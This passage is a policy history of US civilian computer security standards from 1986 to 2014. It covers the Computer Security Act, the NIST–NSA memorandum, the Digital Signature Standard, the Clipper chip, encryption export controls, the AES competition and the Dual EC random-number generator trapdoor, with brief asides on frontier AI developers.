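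The NSA opposed the bill. The CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986), an internal memorandum written that month, describes the NSA's strategy as "one of delay in the hope that time will run out". The CIA's legislative staff recommended letting the NSA lead the opposition. They could have sought an explicit exemption for CIA computers, but the White House budget office did not want them to make the bill more acceptable to the intelligence agencies, because that would make it harder to oppose as a whole. The delay worked. The bill came up at the end of the session under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and it failed.

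Glickman introduced a new version on 6 January 1987 as H.R. 145, which by coincidence or design matched the directive's number. By then Poindexter had lost his job over the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal involving secret arms sales to Iran. The White House had new senior staff and was less willing to defend a secret policy on information. Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, rescinded the Poindexter policy on 16 March after negotiating with the committees handling the bill. Brooks received a letter announcing this the next day. His committee held a hearing that same day, at which Poindexter refused to answer questions, invoking his right not to incriminate himself. The secretary of commerce, the deputy secretary of defense and Carlucci promised to work with Congress on a compromise.

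James Miller, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set out the administration's terms in a letter of 12 May. NBS would treat the NSA's technical guidelines as advice and use them where they suited civilian agencies. Where they did not, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a different standard. An agency that thought a Commerce standard would harm the public interest, including national security, could ask the president to review it. Miller promised the administration's support for a bill on these terms.

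The act was a compromise. The NSA lost its veto over standards for unclassified systems but gained a legal right to have NBS consider its guidelines. Intelligence and military systems stayed outside NBS's authority, and the president could overrule the Secretary of Commerce. Brooks and Glickman got a statute that put a civilian agency in charge, and the Poindexter policy was gone. The science committee approved the bill unanimously on 20 May, the House passed it on 22 June and the Senate on 21 December, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988.

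### What the Act required

U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) covered "sensitive information", meaning unclassified information that, if lost, misused, or accessed or modified without authorisation, "could adversely affect the national interest or the conduct of Federal programs". It also covered personal information protected by the Privacy Act. This definition is almost as broad as Poindexter's, as Richardson complained at the hearings. The committee answered that the definition only set out what NBS's standards should protect and did not create a formal category of restricted information. Each agency would decide which of its own systems held sensitive information.

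Section 3 made NBS responsible for technical, management, physical and administrative standards for the "cost-effective security and privacy" of that information. With the word "cost-effective", Congress put the bureau's approach into law, after GAO had warned about military spending habits. NBS would send its standards to the Secretary of Commerce, who could make them compulsory for federal agencies. Agencies could adopt stricter rules of their own. The secretary could waive a standard that interfered with an agency's mission or cost too much, but had to notify Congress.

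The Act's wording on the NSA was a compromise. Under its statement of purpose, NBS was to draw on the NSA's "technical advice and assistance (including work products)" only "where appropriate". The operative clause was stronger, providing that NBS "shall draw upon computer system technical security guidelines developed by the National Security Agency", but only so far as NBS "determines that such guidelines are consistent with the requirements for protecting sensitive information". NBS therefore had to consider the NSA's guidelines but had the final say on whether to use them. A further clause required NBS to make its standards compatible with those for classified information "to the maximum extent feasible", which gave the NSA's methods another way to influence NBS's standards.

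The Act excluded from NBS's authority systems used for intelligence, for cryptology related to national security, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon, along with others critical to military or intelligence missions. These became known in later law as national security systems. The exclusion did not cover the Defense Department's ordinary administrative computers, such as those for payroll. The Act also excluded any system that operated at all times under the rules for classified information, even if it sometimes processed unclassified data, so that its operators would not have to follow two sets of rules.

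The president could disapprove or change a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees and publish the decision in the Federal Register. An administration could therefore overrule the civilian standard-setter only by acting openly, which the Reagan administration had not done in 1984 or 1986.

The Act also created a Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board. Besides its chairman, it had four members from the computer and telecommunications industry, four outside experts who did not work for manufacturers, and four federal officials, at least one from the NSA. The board could identify problems and report them to the Secretary of Commerce, OMB, the NSA Director and Congress, but had no power to decide anything. Its value was in giving outsiders, including critics, a regular channel to NBS.

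Agencies had six months to identify their systems that held sensitive information and a year to write a security plan for each, proportionate to the harm a loss would cause. They had to send copies to NBS and the NSA "for advice and comment" and revise the plans annually as necessary. They also had to train everyone who managed, used or operated these systems. The Congressional Budget Office expected about 10,000 plans, each taking one or two weeks to write. The planning requirement made agencies think about security before something went wrong, which GAO had found they rarely did. It also gave the NSA a description of the defences of every civilian system that agencies considered sensitive.

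### Limits of the Act

The Act applied to computers that federal agencies ran, or that contractors and other organisations ran on the government's behalf "to accomplish a Federal function". It could cover a state office that paid out federal benefits, but it did not cover a bank's own computers, however important the bank was. NBS could help private companies only "upon request". Under the same definition, the Act would cover a system that a frontier developer ran for a federal agency, but not the servers the developer used to train its own models.

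Section 8 also responded to the visits to the database companies. It provided that nothing in the Act authorised an agency to restrict the collection, use, transfer or sale of privately owned information, or gave it a new reason to refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act. GAO had asked for the freedom of information protection. It had also suggested that agencies announce in advance which systems they meant to call sensitive and let the public comment, but Congress did not adopt this.

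The Act gave NBS no power to inspect anyone, and gave the NSA no general right to do so. NBS had to develop ways of checking whether its standards worked, but the House committee said this was "not an enforcement or compliance determining function". The committee wanted NBS to spend its time writing standards. It described OMB as the watchdog, because OMB could reject an agency's security plan. But a plan shows only what an agency intends to do, and OMB would need someone else to check whether the agency had done it.

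The Act also left NSDD-145 in place. It never mentions the directive, although the House committee believed the new law would cancel the directive's authority over unclassified systems. In July 1987, after the House had passed the bill, the NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987) still set minimum protections for computers across the executive branch and its contractors. That November, The Scientist's *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* reported that the administration had not revised the directive that gave the NSA its leading role.

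*Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) reported that Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association called the Act "a tremendous step forward", though it did not meet all the industry's concerns. NBS lacked the means to use its new authority. Socolar had warned that its capability would have to grow significantly, but the Act provided no money for the work. Congress renamed the bureau NIST later in 1988. The NSA still had most of the government's computer security experts, and in 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together.

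## How the NSA kept its influence, 1989 to 1999

In March 1989, little more than a year after the Computer Security Act became law, the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on applying it. Vice Admiral William Studeman signed for the NSA, and Raymond Kammer, who had testified in support of the bill, signed for NIST as acting director.

### The 1989 memorandum

The text, reprinted in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996), committed NIST to ask for the NSA's help on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms". The Act had called for such help only "where appropriate". NIST also agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computers without retesting them.

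The memorandum set up a Technical Working Group with three members each from NIST and the NSA. The group had to check that any security technique NIST meant to develop for sensitive information was consistent with national security before the public saw it. If the agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and it could then go to the president through the National Security Council. Nobody could act on the issue in the meantime.

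GAO's Milton Socolar, who had testified in support of the Act, criticised these clauses before a House subcommittee that May. The Act let the president overrule a civilian standard, but only openly. *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar, 1989) warned that the new appeal route encouraged the president to intervene before a standard existed, and without telling Congress. A dispute would also halt NIST's work, so Commerce would have to appeal whenever the NSA objected. NIST told GAO that the review covered only proposals for new research. Socolar replied that the NSA could still delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile.

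In written answers to a Houston Chronicle reporter, published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the NSA denied that it had a veto and pointed out that unresolved disputes went to the president. NIST's director testified in May 1992 that he had never referred a dispute to the White House. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, concluded in *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994) that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA far more authority than the Act had. Staff of the two agencies could delay, change or abandon a standard without anyone outside knowing.

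NSA officials told the office that the Act's appeal procedure came too late, because once NIST had published a proposed technique, foreign governments could use it whatever the president decided. This was a serious argument. The officials were less convincing when they said that the procedure had never been used because the two agencies had a good relationship. GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) found that the agencies had disagreed at several working group meetings over a standard for exchanging encryption keys. Neither took the dispute to the secretaries, and NIST did not propose the standard.

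### NSD-42 and the imbalance in resources

On 5 July 1990, President George H. W. Bush replaced most of NSDD-145 with National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (National Security Council, 1990). NSD-42 kept the NSA Director as national manager, with a veto over standards, but only for national security systems. It expressly gave no authority to issue standards for other systems. The directive was classified, and the White House released a partial text only in April 1992, after a Freedom of Information Act request. NIST (1991) told federal agencies in a bulletin that the NSA would still consider requests to assess unclassified systems.

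NSD-42 lasted much longer than its predecessor. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Directive On Security of National Security Systems* (2004) still cited it as the basis for protecting such systems. NSD-42 removed the NSA's formal power over civilian standards, but the NSA's memorandum with NIST stayed in force, and NIST needed the NSA's help.

In 1987 NIST, then called NBS, had 16 people and $1.1 million for computer security. The NSA's programme for unclassified computer security alone had about 300 people and $40 million, and its spending on classified systems was secret. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, NIST's appropriation for this work rose to $2.7 million in 1989 and $4.4 million in 1994, and its staff roughly doubled to between 35 and 38. From 1990 other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, supplied 30 to 40 per cent of the total funding. Congress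 had given NIST the final say over technical advice, but NIST often could not check that advice. A NIST representative told GAO that the institute could not develop and evaluate ciphers without assistance.

The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) proposed giving much of the work on computer security to a single separate organisation, because the main missions of the NSA and NIST limited what each could do. This would have avoided the NSA's conflict of interest, but the new organisation would have had to recruit the specialists that NIST lacked.

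NIST sometimes rejected the NSA's advice. In 1987 the NSA recommended restricting DES to electronic financial transactions, but NIST reaffirmed DES the next year without that restriction. In 1989, however, when NIST wanted a standard to help users generate unpredictable DES keys, the NSA disapproved and withheld its help, and NIST gave up. According to a NIST memorandum described by GAO, the NSA was chiefly concerned that the standard would improve private companies' security by helping them manage their keys better. That concern conflicts with the NSA's 1992 statement to Abernathy that it had always favoured American businesses' use of such technology.

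### The Digital Signature Standard

A digital signature lets the recipient of an electronic document confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps one of a pair of keys private and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check the signature. NIST had invited proposals for such "public-key" methods in 1982 but ended the project at the NSA's request.

The NSA tried again in 1989 through the new working group. NIST's members preferred RSA, a method named after its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. RSA can sign and encrypt documents, and it lets people who have never met exchange secret keys safely. Many large software companies had already licensed it. The NSA excluded RSA from the candidates and took seven months to brief NIST on the NSA's own work. It then offered an algorithm that could only sign documents, which its employee David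 Kravitz had based on published work by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal.

In NSA's algorithm the signer chooses a secret number x and publishes

y = g^x mod p,

where p is a large prime number, g is another public number, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Computing y from x is easy, but working back from y to x, a problem known as the discrete logarithm, becomes harder as p gets longer. Anyone who recovers x can forge the owner's signature. The length of p, called the modulus, therefore limits how secure the signatures can be.

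NIST proposed the algorithm as the Digital Signature Standard in August 1991, with a fixed modulus of 512 bits. It did not at first mention the NSA's part in the design. The civil liberties group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) sued NIST for withholding documents, including minutes of the working group's meetings, and EPIC records that NIST then conceded that the NSA had developed the technology. An NSA official objected that the documents were misleading because the managers of the two agencies had agreed on the standard, and a NIST official insisted that NIST had made the final choice. But other declassified papers, which the Associated Press (2013) reviewed, show that government scientists outside the NSA worried about its role in such standards.

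Critics thought the 512-bit modulus was too short. A panel of the computing society ACM (1994) reported that earlier research had suggested a modulus of this length offered only marginal security. Scientists also complained that a fixed length could not keep up with better methods of attack. GAO testified in May 1992 that the protection was so weak that it might be pointless to make agencies use the standard. Some researchers also feared that whoever chose the prime modulus might create a trap door by picking one of a few weak primes, and so be able to forge signatures. The NSA answered that the primes were public, so anyone could examine them, and it designed a way to generate primes that avoided the weak ones. The agency had also approved the standard for signing some classified data, which suggests that it did not think the design was broken.

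The Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which Congress created in the 1987 Act, told NIST's director in December 1991 that the standard had grave problems. It later called for a national review of encryption policy. Negative public comments on the standard outnumbered endorsements 90 to 13. NIST responded by allowing key lengths from 512 to 1,024 bits in steps of 64, and the Commerce Department adopted the revised standard in May 1994. In August 1999 researchers factored a 512-bit RSA key, which is roughly as hard as breaking a key of the same length under the standard, so the critics had been right to ask for longer keys.

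After the comments, the standard still could not encrypt messages or exchange keys, so companies that wanted those functions had to support RSA as well. NIST had a respectable reason to avoid RSA, which was patented, since it wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying royalties. But GAO also attributed the missing functions to the concerns of the NSA and the FBI. According to documents described in CPSR's *New Docs Reveal NSA Role in Telephony Proposal* (1993), the FBI regarded the signature standard as a "first step". Outsiders who could correct a number in the published specification had no way to restore options that the working group had rejected in classified meetings.

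### The Clipper chip

The FBI and the NSA wanted the public to have encryption that the government could read when it had legal authority. In 1990 the NSA offered NIST a key escrow system, in which third parties would hold copies of the keys. NIST refused because it required a public algorithm that would also run in software, and the NSA's algorithm met neither condition. Two years later AT&T announced a mass-market telephone device that encrypted calls with DES. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the NSA's system as its own policy and directed NIST to write a standard for it.

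The system used a tamper-resistant chip, Clipper, containing a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack had 80-bit keys, giving it about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. NIST invited outside experts to examine the cipher, and they found it strong but had too little time for a full investigation. Keeping Skipjack classified served both to protect the NSA's methods and to stop anyone from building a device that used the cipher without the escrow feature.

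At the start of a call, the two telephones established an 80-bit session key for that conversation alone. The Clipper chip in each telephone encrypted the session key with a permanent key unique to that chip. It combined the result with its identification number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors, and encrypted the whole with a key common to all Clipper chips. It sent this 128-bit package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, ahead of the conversation. The receiving telephone would not decrypt the call unless its chip validated the field.

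Police who tapped the line with a court order would hear only noise, so they would record the call and send the tape to the FBI. A device there would open the access field and read the chip's identification number. The FBI would then present the number and its legal authority to two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. Each agent held one 80-bit component of the chip's permanent key. Neither component alone revealed anything about the key, but combining the two bit by bit produced it. The device could then decrypt the session key and the conversation.

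The split protected users against one dishonest official, or a thief who broke into one of the two databases. But once the FBI had the permanent key, it could decrypt any other call made with that chip. The ACM panel reported that the police had to erase the key when their authority expired, but the Justice Department's procedures gave people no right to have evidence thrown out if officials broke the rules. NIST originally estimated that the escrow facilities would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The annual cost alone was more than three times NIST's appropriation for computer security.

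### The case for escrow

Congress had authorised wiretaps under court supervision in 1968, and defenders of escrow argued that Clipper preserved this power without expanding it. In 1991 the FBI warned that encryption could give criminals a "sanctuary immune from judicially authorized collection of evidence". FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress in March 1994 that an informal survey had found 91 recent court orders that police could not fully carry out. He cited them to support a separate proposal to make telephone companies keep their networks open to wiretaps. At least 59 of the 91 involved special calling features or cellular telephones, so the survey was weak evidence about encryption. But few people owned encrypting telephones yet, and the FBI was trying to prevent the problem before it became common.

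Supporters also argued that escrow would improve privacy. Most people had no encryption on their calls, and Clipper would give them a strong cipher from the government's best codemakers. Supporters expected an electronic record of each key release, which would make illegal wiretaps easier to discover. Buying a Clipper telephone would be voluntary. NSA officials described their role as advising NIST and the FBI, as the Computer Security Act allowed.

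The voluntary design also weakened the law-enforcement case, since a criminal who knew about the escrow could buy a different product. Privacy groups therefore feared that the government would later ban other encryption. Even without a ban, the system could preserve wiretaps only if it drove competing products from the market. AT&T withdrew the DES version of its telephone after the government approached it, and sold a Clipper version alongside versions that used its own ciphers. The government also offered easier export rules for escrowed products, though the NSA denied using export controls to force companies to adopt escrow.

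NIST (1994) acknowledged that nearly all the public comments from industry and individuals opposed the Escrowed Encryption Standard. It thought many of the critics either misunderstood that the standard would be voluntary or doubted it. NIST made technical and editorial changes, and the Secretary of Commerce approved the standard in February 1994. Federal agencies could use it or another approved cipher, such as DES. Manufacturers of chips that used the standard still needed the NSA's specifications and approval, so the civilian standard depended on an intelligence agency for its technical contents.

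### Blaze's finding

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to use Skipjack while defeating the escrow. He worked with public material and a prototype card that used the same system for computers. The receiving chip could not check the encrypted session key against the escrow agents' records, so it relied on the 16-bit checksum to decide whether an access field was genuine. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random fields to his own chip until it accepted one, which took less than an hour on average, and then send that field with his message.

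The recipient's chip would then decrypt the message normally. An investigator who opened the field would find a meaningless identification number and an unusable session key. One participant could use this method without the other's help. The ACM panel thought it practical for electronic mail but probably not for the existing secure telephones. The flaw was in the part of the system meant to serve the police. Blaze had not broken Skipjack, and honest users' messages were as safe as before.

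The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a more open inspection could have dealt with such problems before the government issued the standard. The outside experts had examined the cipher, but a strong cipher did not guarantee that the rest of the design worked. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore promised to work with industry on other kinds of escrow, including software-based escrow. Few private customers bought Clipper telephones, and the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998.

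The idea behind Clipper remained official policy after the chip failed. *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, a summary from the mid-1990s, included the rule that government standards "should not harm law enforcement or national security". NIST could hardly follow that rule without asking the FBI and the NSA what would cause such harm.

### Export controls on encryption

Export controls gave the NSA influence over companies that did not have to follow federal standards. Encryption for keeping messages secret was generally on the Munitions List, which the State Department administered under arms export law. The Commerce Department's export list had looser rules. According to GAO, the NSA's technical review determined which list a product belonged on and, if it was a munition, whether a company could export it. The detailed criteria were generally classified, so companies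 had to infer them from previous decisions or ask the NSA.

Companies could usually export DES products only to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American firms. From July 1992 they could get quick approval for mass-market software that used certain other ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. Searching all 40-bit keys takes about one 65,000th as much work as searching all 56-bit keys, the length used in DES. Some companies made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Others decided that strong encryption was not worth the cost of developing it, so export rules could also reduce the security available to Americans.

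The State Department concluded in January 1992 that nobody could control software on general sale, and proposed moving it to the Commerce Department's list. The Defense Department refused, and the NSA won its appeal to a senior State Department official. By April 1994 the Software Publishers Association had counted 763 encryption products worldwide, 340 of them from outside the United States. Its members argued that the controls only sent customers to foreign suppliers.

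Defenders of the controls thought these counts measured the wrong thing. They argued that a separate encryption program on the internet did little damage to American intelligence because few people would bother to use it. The danger was encryption built into popular American software, which would protect people who had never thought about it. This argument was sound, since the default settings of a few American products determined how much foreign traffic the NSA could read. The NSA also told Abernathy that it approved more than 90 per cent of the licence applications the State Department referred to it, but that figure leaves out products that companies weakened in advance or never tried to export.

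*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an independent National Research Council study that Congress had requested in 1993, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The committee recommended that the law not restrict encryption within the United States, that companies be able to export DES products easily, and that the government gain experience with escrow before promoting it aggressively. It wanted to relax export controls gradually, not abolish them. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, and they reported that the public could debate the policy reasonably without seeing the classified evidence. Their conclusion carried weight because officials had often answered critics by citing classified information.

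In November 1996, President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, under the system Commerce would use against Anthropic's models in 2026. The new rules let companies export 56-bit products for up to two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a form of escrow. The Defense Department could still object to licences, and the Justice Department gained a part in the reviews, so the security agencies kept a say in Commerce's encryption decisions.

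The courts also considered whether the rules restricted speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining its method. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that the First Amendment protected source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as speech. She then held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it let officials suppress speech before publication without adequate safeguards. The Justice Department had warned of a similar problem in its 1978 opinion.

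Patel ruled against the new rules in 1997 because moving the controls to Commerce had not fixed the defect. A federal appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. That September, however, the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and Bernstein never obtained a binding appellate ruling. His victories put pressure on the government, but so did companies' lost sales and the growth of internet commerce.

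In 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. It announced a much larger change on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the court withdrew the Bernstein decision. Under the rules that followed in January 2000, programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Companies could sell encryption of any key length to most private customers abroad, but they still had to submit their products for a single technical review first and send the NSA a copy of each request.

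## Open competitions and a covertly weakened standard, 1997 to 2022

In January 1997, while the government was still tying encryption exports to key recovery, NIST began looking for a cipher to replace DES. Clipper had made companies and academics suspicious of any cipher from the government. Smid, who led the project, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that some people questioned whether NIST should write encryption standards at all. He and his colleagues decided that outsiders should design the new cipher, attack it and help choose it.

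### The Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST first asked the public what to require of the new cipher, which it called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Attendees at a workshop that April chose the main key lengths, which spared NIST another argument like the one over DES's 56-bit key. The final call for entries required keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Even a 128-bit key has 2^72 (about 4.7 × 10^21) times as many possible values as a DES key.

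NIST had no money for outside research, so it offered the winner prestige and everyone else a good subject for papers. It received 15 complete entries from at least ten countries. The designers presented them in California in August 1998, and audience members proposed attacks right there. By the next conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15, including Deutsche Telekom's entry. NIST asked attendees which ciphers should go forward. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against, while an Australian entry got one in favour and 86 against. NIST treated the vote as informal advice, but it showed that experts clearly agreed about which entries were weak.

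NIST named five finalists in August 1999, then received 136 sets of public comments and posted them on its website. In *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) explain that NIST considered scoring the finalists numerically but decided against it because there was no agreement on how much each criterion should count. It made an overall judgement instead, with security as the most important factor. It chose only one cipher because companies would otherwise have had to build several into their products and check each for patent problems.

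In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, largely because it ran well on everything from large computers to smart cards. The designers of the other four finalists had named it as the rival they would favour, provided it had at least 18 rounds of scrambling. NIST kept the original 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length. Critics of that decision could examine the cipher, the attacks on it and NIST's reasons.

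The NSA played a small part. It did not object to the competition when NIST asked at the outset. It also decided not to enter its own cipher, which relieved Smid, since a win would have looked rigged and a loss would have been embarrassing. The agency simulated how fast the finalists would run in hardware, and its report became public in May 2000, according to NIST.

The two agencies never worked out what NIST should do if the NSA told it about a classified weakness in one of the candidates. NIST would have had to reject the cipher without saying why. Smid writes that NIST went ahead and hoped the problem would not arise, and it didn't.

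NIST approved AES in December 2001. In 2003 the NSA accepted AES for secret information and, with the two longer key lengths, for top secret information. It would probably not have done so if it knew of a serious flaw. NIST's testing programme has since validated more than 5,770 implementations of AES, compared with fewer than 700 of DES.

An open competition suits ciphers because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works. NIST could publish the rules for guarding model weights and invite criticism, but a frontier developer could hardly publish the layout of its network.

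### A random-number generator with a trapdoor

During the same years, NIST worked on standards for random-number generators without holding a competition, together with X9, an industry committee that writes standards for financial services. Computers need random numbers to make keys that nobody can guess. A generator starts with a little real randomness and stretches it into a long series of numbers. It stores a number, called the state, which it uses to compute each output and then updates. Anyone who learns the state can compute all the later outputs and any keys made from them.

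In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), used an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. Computing sQ from s and Q is easy, but recovering s from Q and sQ is infeasible, as with the discrete logarithms behind the Digital Signature Standard.

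The standard listed two public points, P and Q. If x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point and the current state is s₁, the generator computes

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

s₂ = x(s₁P).

The generator drops 16 of the 256 bits of r₁ and outputs the rest, and s₂ becomes the next state. Someone who sees the output can't work back to s₁, and so shouldn't be able to find s₂.

But there is also a number d for which P = dQ. Whoever generates the two points can easily do it in a way that reveals d, while nobody else can feasibly calculate it. The holder of d takes one output, tries each of the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and uses the curve's equation to find the matching y-coordinate. The correct guess gives the point R = s₁Q, or its mirror image, which works equally well. Multiplying by d gives

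dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.

The x-coordinate of this point is s₂, the next state. The attacker never learns s₁, but he can use s₂ to compute everything the generator will produce until it receives fresh randomness.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen tested the attack with several colleagues on the encryption that protects websites, and they describe the results in *Dual EC* (2015). When a server sets up a secure connection, it sends some random numbers openly and uses others to make secret keys. The real d is not public, so the team replaced P and Q in common software with points for which they knew d. Using 16 processors, they broke a connection made with one version of BSAFE, a software library from RSA Security, in less than three seconds. Another version took about an hour, and Microsoft's software took between one and three hours.

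### Why NIST accepted it

The standard did not mention that the NSA had supplied Dual EC. It listed two NIST employees as its authors: Elaine Barker, who had worked on AES, and John Kelsey, who had helped design one of the AES finalists. Kelsey was an expert on a different kind of cryptography. In a draft passage on the mathematics behind Dual EC, he admitted, "I'm really blowing smoke here," and asked for help from someone who understood the subject, such as "one of the NSA guys".

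In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public half of a random private key. He said Q could have been generated in a way that made it much harder for anyone to know such a key, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it." An attacker would need that private key. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why the answer mattered.

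Two members of the X9 committee from the company Certicom had discovered the trapdoor by January 2005, and the committee learned of it that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices using them to qualify for government certification. NIST added instructions for generating other points, but the standard advised against using other points, and a product could be certified only if it used the NSA's.

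Before NIST published the standard, outside researchers also found that the generator's output was biased. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed this in March 2006, and two researchers in the Netherlands improved on his attack in May. NIST could have reduced the bias by having the generator output fewer bits at a time. This would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because the holder of d would have had too many missing bits to guess. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, later reviewed the case for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT). In his contribution to VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), he writes that the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this.

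A March 2007 revision made the trapdoor more useful. Some software mixed extra data into the state between requests, which often stopped the attack. NIST's revision required the generator to update its state once more after each request, which let the holder of d recover the state before the new data went in. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could have done this more simply without helping an attacker, though that does not prove a bad motive.

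In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly warned of the trapdoor, explaining it at a large cryptography conference. In November, Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST told him it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the standard unchanged. Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use a generator so slow and so heavily criticised.

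Public reviewers had therefore found the bias before publication and the trapdoor about a year afterward. Their findings did not make NIST act on either problem or reveal which companies were using the generator. The process was also less open than the one for AES. X9 charged for its documents, so few outsiders read the early drafts or knew that committee members had already discussed a trapdoor.

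### The disclosures of 2013

On 5 September 2013 three news organisations reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents showed that the NSA had a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards, so that it could read messages that customers believed were safe. *The New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in a standard NIST adopted in 2006. Within five days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, a random-number generator in that standard. It removed the generator from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014.

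More than 50 certified products included Dual EC, though many may never have used it. It was the default generator in RSA Security's BSAFE library. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had assumed that nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow. This innocent explanation would account for the NSA wanting its own points certified, but not for the reported payment or for the agency stopping Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q. George also said nobody had shown that the attack worked in real life, but the researchers had posted their tests on website encryption the month before.

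Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. The evidence is strong, but only publishing d would settle the matter.

He also argued that such a weakness makes users less safe from criminals and foreign governments, even if only the NSA is meant to exploit it. The firewall maker Juniper Networks provided an example in December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own value of Q, and outside researchers found that someone had replaced that value in 2012. Whoever chose the new value could have decrypted customers' private traffic. The intruder had to change little because the generator's design already allowed for a trapdoor.

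### The 2014 review of NIST

VCAT appointed seven outside experts, including Felten and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA. They held two conference calls and spent a day with NIST's staff, whom they found candid. The NSA sent nobody to the meeting and was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, concluded that NIST had been negligent but could not tell whether it had also been complicit.

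Felten found that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA". NIST had nobody on its staff with expertise in elliptic curves, and its employees were dividing their time among many projects. They had asked whether Dual EC contained a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard should include something that could contain one. They could have answered the second question without knowing the NSA's intentions. They could also have removed the doubt by choosing new points at random in public.

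NIST had the legal authority to refuse Dual EC. The 2002 law that replaced the Computer Security Act kept NIST responsible for standards on unclassified systems and required it only to consult the NSA, as NIST noted when it released the review. The 1989 memorandum, under which work stopped during a dispute, was still in force when NIST adopted Dual EC. But NIST's staff trusted the NSA's advice and could not check it, so the NSA did not need to start a dispute. The agencies replaced the memorandum in 2010 and dropped the clause that halted work, though their joint working group still had to review techniques before the public saw them.

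The panel also examined elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for NIST's signature standard. The NSA had chosen starting numbers, called seeds, and a public procedure turned each seed into a curve. The agency could not pick a particular curve, but it could try many seeds. Felten explained that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency would need about a million attempts to find a seed that produced one. He had no evidence that this had happened, and most experts thought the curves were sound. He still wanted NIST to generate new ones publicly, because users could not rule out such a search.

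VCAT recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. The panel's members disagreed about how close the two agencies should remain. Preneel thought the law should ideally stop requiring NIST to coordinate with the NSA. Steven Lipner of Microsoft thought it would be shortsighted to give up the NSA's expertise. There was good evidence for his view, since the NSA had strengthened DES's tables and suggested an improvement to NIST's Secure Hash Algorithm, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Lipner proposed that whenever NIST relied on a classified evaluation, it should also publish an unclassified one with consistent results. This would have exposed the lack of a good public case for Dual EC.

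During the review, NIST said it would now require standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. NIST says it completed new rules for developing cryptographic standards in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. The rules made it easier to see how NIST reached a decision, but NIST still needed enough specialists to make good decisions.

### The proposal to split the NSA

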